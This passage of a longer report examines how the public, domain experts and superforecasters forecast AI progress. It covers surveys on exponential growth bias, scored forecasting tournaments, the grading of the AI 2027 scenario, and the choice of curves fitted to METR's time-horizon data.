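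The public's timelines became even shorter after the release of ChatGPT. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of surveys by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, reports that the median estimate in 2023 was two years until AI with "general intelligence" and five years until "human-level" AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the same surveys, calls these timelines surprisingly short. Many researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents did not have a very definite event in mind. Short timelines are also not universal. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of Swedes, many respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years.

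A single habit could produce both of Meikle's results, even if people don't misread growth. Someone who knows little about AI and answers "in a decade or so" to every question will give dates that are too late for machines that already exist and too early for machines that experts consider remote. The median dates in his first study fit this explanation, since all of them are multiples of five, but he didn't test it.

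Expert forecasts are also a doubtful standard for judging other people's. In a pilot study by Meikle, 100 people gave a median of 2055 for the year when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely cited AI textbook, had told him 2025 or 2030, and said he was more pessimistic than most experts. The year 2025 has passed, and people still do nearly all the driving.

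### A dollar in the bank

Meikle's third study was meant to explain why people would underestimate AI, but its questions were about money. Each of 455 people imagined depositing one dollar at one of six growth rates and guessed, without calculating, the balance after 20 and 40 years. The correct balances in this table are calculated from the growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
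|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

Meikle scored the guesses by how many dollars they were off. The median error after 20 years rose from $3.73 at 10% growth to $3.66 quadrillion at 500%, and he concluded that people become less accurate as growth speeds up. But this error would have risen sharply even if everybody in every group had written "$100", because the correct answer rose sharply. The share of guesses that were too low is more informative. It climbs quickly up to 50% growth and then can barely rise further, because nearly every guess is already too low.

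The $3.73 error at the lowest rate matches the error from adding ten cents a year to reach $3, so simple addition may explain many of these answers.

METR's seven-month doubling time equals growth of about 230% a year, a rate at which nearly everyone guessed too low. But few people extend a capability curve for 20 years, and the error is much smaller over two or three years.

### Conclusions people would rather not reach

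The remaining three studies concern motivated reasoning. In the fourth, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and then how quickly computers improve each year. Meikle used the two answers to project 50 years ahead and showed each person the result. A person who had put humans ahead by a factor of 1,000 and chosen growth of 50% a year saw a projection that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half of the conditions compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. Everyone then rated their agreement with the projection from 1 to 7.

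Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. It makes sense to look at this subgroup because at 50% growth computers overtake from every starting point offered, while at 1% humans stay ahead if the respondent initially placed them ahead.

Meikle concludes that people accept the premises and reject the implications when these are unpleasant. "Reject" is too strong, because all four averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4. In the full sample, the difference between the species is a quarter of a point, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Participants also had good reason to doubt the projection, since saying that computers improve by 50% a year doesn't imply that they will do so for 50 years. Disagreement could therefore reflect an expected slowdown. That doubt applies to both species,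 so it can't explain the gap between them. But people may find it more plausible that computers will outdo chimpanzees than that they will outdo humans, whether or not they would mind being outdone.

The fifth study varied the consequences directly. Its 639 participants read four predictions, for instance that by 2060 computers will be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. Meikle gave one group only the predictions, added a benefit for a second group, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and added a harm for a third, such as mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the bare predictions, 4.15 with a benefit and 3.66 with a harm.

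Pleasant consequences therefore did not make people more likely to agree, while unpleasant ones lowered agreement by half a point. But the added clauses are separate claims, so a person could accept the forecast about AI and still disagree with the sentence. If all cars drive themselves, it follows almost automatically that passengers can sleep or watch films, but the harmful version added that the law will forbid humans to drive, which doesn't follow.

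In the sixth study, with 909 people, Meikle tested whether unwelcome consequences make exponential growth bias worse. He told participants that computers were either helping or replacing people in a growing number of jobs, and asked whether they agreed that this would extend to essentially all jobs by a given date. The date was 4516 when the number grew by a fixed 50,000 jobs a year, 2101 when it grew by 10% a year, and 2055 when it grew by 50% a year.

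People agreed more with the helpful version (4.09 against 3.48), and more with the slowest growth than with the fastest (3.99 against 3.63). The second difference is weak evidence of a bias about growth, because a change is more likely to happen by 4516 than by 2055. The 2055 date is also wrong. Starting from 50,000 jobs, growth of 50% a year passes the 125 million jobs in Meikle's example in 2038. Meikle looked for a larger effect of growth rate when the consequences were bad, but didn't find one. He suggests that he might have found one with a bigger sample, but so far, with 909 people, there is no sign that the two biases reinforce each other.

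Meikle and Bonner published a six-page journal article on this research, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in 2024. A University of Kansas press article, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. It reports that people resist unpleasant implications even when they chose the growth rate themselves, which matches the design of the dissertation's fourth study. A sample question asks people how they feel about a future 20 years away in which AI equals human intelligence. None of the dissertation's six studies includes this question, so the journal article contains at least some new material. The press article does not mention the failed comparison with experts. An error in it shows how hard exponential growth is to handle without a calculator. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times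 comes to more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Motivated reasoning could just as well make people expect AI too soon. Meikle suggests that experts may be overoptimistic about problems they are trying to solve. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered experiments in which German citizens' attitudes towards AI biased their reasoning about its use in three policy areas. The experiments concerned governments' use of AI, not its rate of progress, but they give a reason to suspect that enthusiasts and opponents would read the same capability curve differently. Meikle varied how welcome the consequences were, but didn't compare people who hope for fast progress with people who fear it.

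### Telling people that AI is close

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults to test whether telling people how soon AI might arrive makes them less likely to underestimate it. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by one of three dates (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

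Reading a forecast made people slightly more worried about unemployment from technology when the three groups were combined. Earlier dates did not generally worry them more than later ones, and support for the policies did not change. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang think people may have found it more credible than a warning about 2026, then less than three years away. The article also reports that beliefs about when job losses would occur hardly changed.

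The participants may have been unmoved because they did not believe the predicted date, or because they believed it but did not want new policies. Their estimates of when jobs would be lost barely changed, which suggests disbelief. A sentence about what experts predict is easy to dismiss, and a chart of dated measurements may or may not be harder to dismiss. The experiment could also have missed small effects. With four equal groups of 610, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, roughly the gap between humans and chimpanzees in Meikle's fourth study.

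Zhang had found similar results in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). The experiments made people more aware of workplace automation without increasing their support for policies to prepare for it. Public opinion may have changed since 2024. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Menon and Zhang asked different questions, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

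Experts did not change their minds much either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those he emailed. They rated nine statements about AI and its risks, read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, a magazine article on preventing misuse of AI, served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the rise. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between passages.

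Field was mainly interested in beliefs about safety, but one of his nine statements concerned pace. The statement was that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Before the reading, 42% agreed.

Some written comments are more useful here than the ratings. One respondent complained about the reading, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and argued that the same logic, applied to Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), would lead to impossibly small transistors. Another objected to projecting a certain number of tenfold improvements over a certain number of years. Both understood compounding but rejected the assumption that the trend would continue, so a clearer chart of it would probably not have persuaded them.

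In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial at Cornell University, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one video each in June 2026, according to their registry entry. The video would be about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. Half of the participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. The outcomes include expectations about the labour market and support for regulation. Neither the videos nor the reminder gives a growth rate or a date, so the trial will provide little evidence about pace. The entry lists no results.

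### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies randomly assigns participants to different versions of an AI capability chart, and none recruits officials as a group. At least one of the passages Field used contained an argument from a trend, but the passages differed in author, subject and tone, so comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of a graph. We can therefore only infer how a chart's design changes what officials expect from AI, based on studies of other kinds of growth and other kinds of readers.

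Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could chart one set of measurements, such as METR's time horizons, and show it to officials who work on AI policy and to a comparison group from the public. Each person would see one randomly chosen version of the chart. The versions would differ in one feature at a time, such as whether the axis is linear or logarithmic, whether the chart starts in 2019 or 2024, or whether it includes confidence intervals.

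Participants should then give the horizon they expect after one, two and three years, the doubling time they assumed, and a range they are 90% sure of. Comparing the first two answers would show whether a low forecast comes from miscalculation or from an expected slowdown. Officials could also say what year they would review a rule that applies to models above a certain horizon, which would show whether reading the curve differently leads to a different decision.

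Two additions would address the weaknesses of the existing studies. Before showing the chart, researchers could ask participants which recent AI results they had heard of, to measure how much news they had missed, which Meikle left open. Researchers could also show some participants the same dots under a neutral label, such as the output of an unnamed machine. Equally low forecasts from both charts would mean that people misread the curve, while low forecasts from only the AI chart would mean that their beliefs about AI are the cause. A third label could describe the same capability as a threat, to test for motivated reasoning without adding a new claim about unemployment or the law.

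Recruiting enough officials would be the main obstacle. The researchers would need about 250 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two versions, and few governments have that many officials working on AI. Each official could instead read several charts with different invented data in random order. The researchers could then compare each person's answers across charts, which would require fewer people. They could also score answers about invented data immediately, without waiting for new models.

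## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Enough time has passed to compare several hundred forecasters' predictions of real AI progress with the results. In 2021 and 2022, most of them greatly underestimated language model progress. Forecasts since then have been both too high and too low, and some errors came more from the question or the starting figure than from how forecasters read a curve.

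### How scoring works

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36, worse than if he had answered 50%. This is weak evidence against him, because events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. The paper also lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Musk gave no probability and no test of whether the forecast had come true, so the grader could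 only call it "mostly false".

Squaring the difference rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, whereas stating 100% to sound decisive gives a worse 0.30. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, now converts Brier scores to a scale on which coin-flipping earns 50% and perfect foresight 100%. The conversion changes nobody's rank, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

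Forecasters predict a number, such as a test score, by assigning probabilities to a range of values, and the scorer checks where the result falls. If a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as their stated probabilities imply, one result in twenty should be above their 95th percentile. Checking calibration therefore takes dozens of results.

AI questions rarely supply dozens of separate results, because one good model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once. If the errors on k questions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

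k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. A forecaster who got all five right has been right slightly more than once.

A forecast can miss because the forecaster misread the trend, because the trend changed afterwards, or because the question was loose enough for several different results to answer it. To tell these apart, a scorer needs the forecaster's assumed growth rate and starting level, measurements from before and after the forecast, and the exact rule for settling the question. Few records contain all of these. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

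### The contest of 2021

One of the oldest sets of forecasts dates from 2019, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The same article cites a July 2021 check of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

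A month after that check, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, where professional forecasters are paid for accuracy, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. They predicted the best score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. When the contest opened, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on video recognition, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

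The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low because a model called Minerva scored 50.3%, a result its makers released on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The timing doesn't fully excuse the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. He had found Hypermind's forecast of just over 50% for 2025 surprisingly bold.

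Some of the overconfidence came from the software, because Hypermind capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He thought his range for MATH would very likely still have been too low.

When the contest began, researchers had tested only a couple of models on MATH, so forecasters had hardly any trend to go on. The way scores usually change on new benchmarks would have been a better guide. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, a language test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who knew of a few such jumps had reason to give a wide range, even without knowing when the next one would come.

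Forecasts for the following year were better overall. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done about as well as he had, but that Hypermind's forecasters had again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although he had estimated that combining two existing techniques alone would give 74.2%. He warned that two questions are a small sample.

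Because he had written down his reasons as well as a percentage, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the actual sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

His readers also found an ambiguity. Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Calculators were not allowed, but that rule appeared in a comment from early 2022 and apparently not in the text of the Metaculus question. Counting results that use such tools would raise the score by almost 15 points, nearly as much as the whole year's progress.

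### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. On four of these questions, both groups greatly underestimated how well language models and other AI systems would perform.

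| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give evidence favouring the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, that models learned to reason sooner than people thought, the evidence is closer to the typical ratio for one result, about 3 to 1. The true figure is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 3 to 1.

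The superforecasters erred partly because they lacked recent news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH accuracy in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, which the experts may have heard about in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament.

The climate questions suggest another reason for the experts' lead on AI, since the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress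 helped the experts in AI but hurt them in climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's typical member beat a program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat the program either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. The result is therefore a reason to start from the trend, but it can't show that extending the trend is the best way to forecast AI.

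### Predictions for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 come from a larger group, with a better record of how people reasoned. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most with some experience in AI, to predict AI progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
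|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
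| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These respondents expected rapid progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, so a good one-year record is weak support for a forecaster's views about the 2030s. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term catastrophe.

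A few dozen people explained their answers, which helps explain some of the misses. On Cybench, several argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from existing scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of an S-curve and finish near 90%. Epoch AI found this argument reasonable and could not fully explain why the scores ended lower.

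The revenue forecasts were too low for two reasons, which contributed roughly equally in proportional terms. First, the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' combined rate was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Second, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times.

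Some of the forecast scores depend on what counted as the result. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote up the survey, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although other companies' newer models might have done better. OpenAI's o3 came out around the time of the survey, raising the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The organisers updated the starting values several weeks into the survey, so not all forecasters worked from the same ones.

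### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The most closely examined forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

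The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the graders averaged within each subject and then across subjects, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, up to 26 points higher. The graders preferred the lower figure because how much capability a given amount of computing power produces is less certain than the growth in computing power itself, which is a sensible reason.

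The scenario's errors did not all have the same cause. It overestimated growth on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. On time horizons, progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph the group originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a corrected run of the same model. A critic using the first graph and a supporter using the second could accept every measurement and still disagree over whether the forecast had failed.

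The low score for AI's contribution to research had another source. The scenario came out before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had therefore set the value for early 2025 too high, and that its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed most of the shortfall to this lower starting level rather than to slower growth.

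OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

Eli Lifland, one of the creators of AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, the scenario was not exactly anyone's median forecast. Its creators wanted a plausible, detailed story, and each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. Grading the scenario shows how fast the world is moving compared with the story, but reveals little about its creators' calibration.

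### An expert panel and a three-hour horizon

The best current test of how experts read METR's curve comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

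That one model passed the public's median for the whole year and covered almost nine-tenths of the doublings the experts had forecast. The question stays open until the end of December. The answer may depend partly on which models METR has measured by then and on whose figures people use, since all three medians would already be too low if Naam's figure of four hours for the same model were used.

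Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between the survey's launch and the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run figure since 2019. A doubling time of four months, closer to the faster pace since 2024, would have led to 6.4 hours. If the panel's forecast turns out too low, its experts probably used the older trend or forecast less growth than the newer one implied, as people do in forecasting experiments. The faster pace was visible before April, so a later change in the trend would not fully explain the error.

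A second answer also suggests damping. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs. But a sudden jump in doubling time from seven months to almost three years is hard to explain unless many experts expected a sharp slowdown or never compared their two answers. LEAP also collects written reasons, which could show how many experts did each.

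The superforecasters, who trailed the experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, now expect slightly faster progress than they do.

### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be scored yet, although people often treat a change in a forecast as if it were a score. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a system on sale to customers that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

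The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as evidence does. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changes in framing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

Metaculus forecasts of AGI have moved earlier over the long run. Sarma and colleagues report that they went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, which would mean around 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus' own list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", so the second forecast seems to have moved later.

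A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later even if the earlier one wasn't a mistake. A forecaster who in January 2026 considers every arrival date from then to January 2034 equally likely has a median of January 2030. If two years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to January 2031 because the first two years of dates have been ruled out.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier within a year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,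 2026) made only a slight further change. It also says the weakness of extrapolating METR's time horizons for this purpose is that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job.

In November, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the gain. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

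This revision contains a forecast that can be scored roughly. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had assigned under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Other forecasters were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15-fold and 1.3-fold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

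But the result is itself an estimate, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.6, and Greenblatt was right if the true figure is at the bottom of that range. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam notes that the length of real research tasks that AI could handle inside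 OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's curve implied.

Lifland and colleagues tried to determine whether their model had used the wrong numbers or the wrong structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Zvi thinks most people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a faster pace. In his view, they misread public evidence, and the trend had changed well before they noticed. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

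The new dates depend heavily on one measurement. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold figure for November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May moved the median later, because it made the speed-up look less abrupt. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

These forecasts will be awkward to score at the end of 2027. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though several of the companies' leaders have publicly supported one, and the milestone depends on what a company *would* choose if it had to give up either its researchers or its AI. Anthropic's forecast is also awkward to score, because it included no test that would show whether it had come true. As Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts, the company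 told the US government in March 2025 to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a date that has almost arrived.

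## Different curves fitted to the same data

Forecasters can agree on every data point in METR's chart, yet their forecasts for 2028 can still differ by a factor of ten or more, because they can reasonably choose different points to include and different kinds of curve to fit.

### Where the line begins

In January 2026 METR published updated time horizons after adding longer tasks to its test. It reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table projects each rate forward two years from a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

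| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 760 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 4,700 hours |

A working month has about 167 hours, so these forecasts range from a little over a month of human work to more than two years. Less extreme choices still leave a wide gap. A 16-hour time horizon grows to about 170 hours in two years at the seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at ten times a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives about 1,600 hours over the same two years.

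A long window has more dots, but the early ones belong to models such as GPT-2, which have little in common with today's. A short window describes the present better, on less evidence. When METR first suggested that the pace might have picked up in 2024, it had six data points to go on. The uncertainty in a fitted slope is roughly

s / √Σ(T − T̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the dots around the line, T is each model's release date and T̄ is the average date. More dots reduce the uncertainty, and so does spreading them over a longer period.

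Kwa, who helped create the measure, writes in a note for METR that the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, one standard deviation is about half a doubling. Suppose six models, released at equal intervals over a year, show a doubling time of 3.5 months. Its 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 6.8 months, which barely excludes the old trend. With twelve models over two years, the interval would run from about three to four months. The real intervals are probably slightly narrower, because the models share some of their errors.

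The newest data point can also make a curve fitted to a short window misleading. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the newer model's interval ranged from no gain to an elevenfold gain. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration in those months was real.

Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks and relies on estimates, a problem that more data points would not fix. If those estimates are systematically too long, the newest models look better than they are, and part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 comes from errors in the estimates.

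The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts is growing any faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies. The line looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. A chart of frontier models can steepen in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

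### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

All of these forecasts assume that the line stays straight on a logarithmic axis. The main alternative is a logistic curve, with a ceiling K and an inflection point t₀:

H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters. Without the 1, the formula becomes E = K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Comparing the two gives

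H/E = 1 − H/K

A logistic curve is 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and half as high as the exponential when it reaches 50%. METR's usual error bar is also a factor of two, so you can't detect a ceiling from a single model's horizon until progress is about halfway there. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times, or a little over a year if horizons started out doubling every four months.

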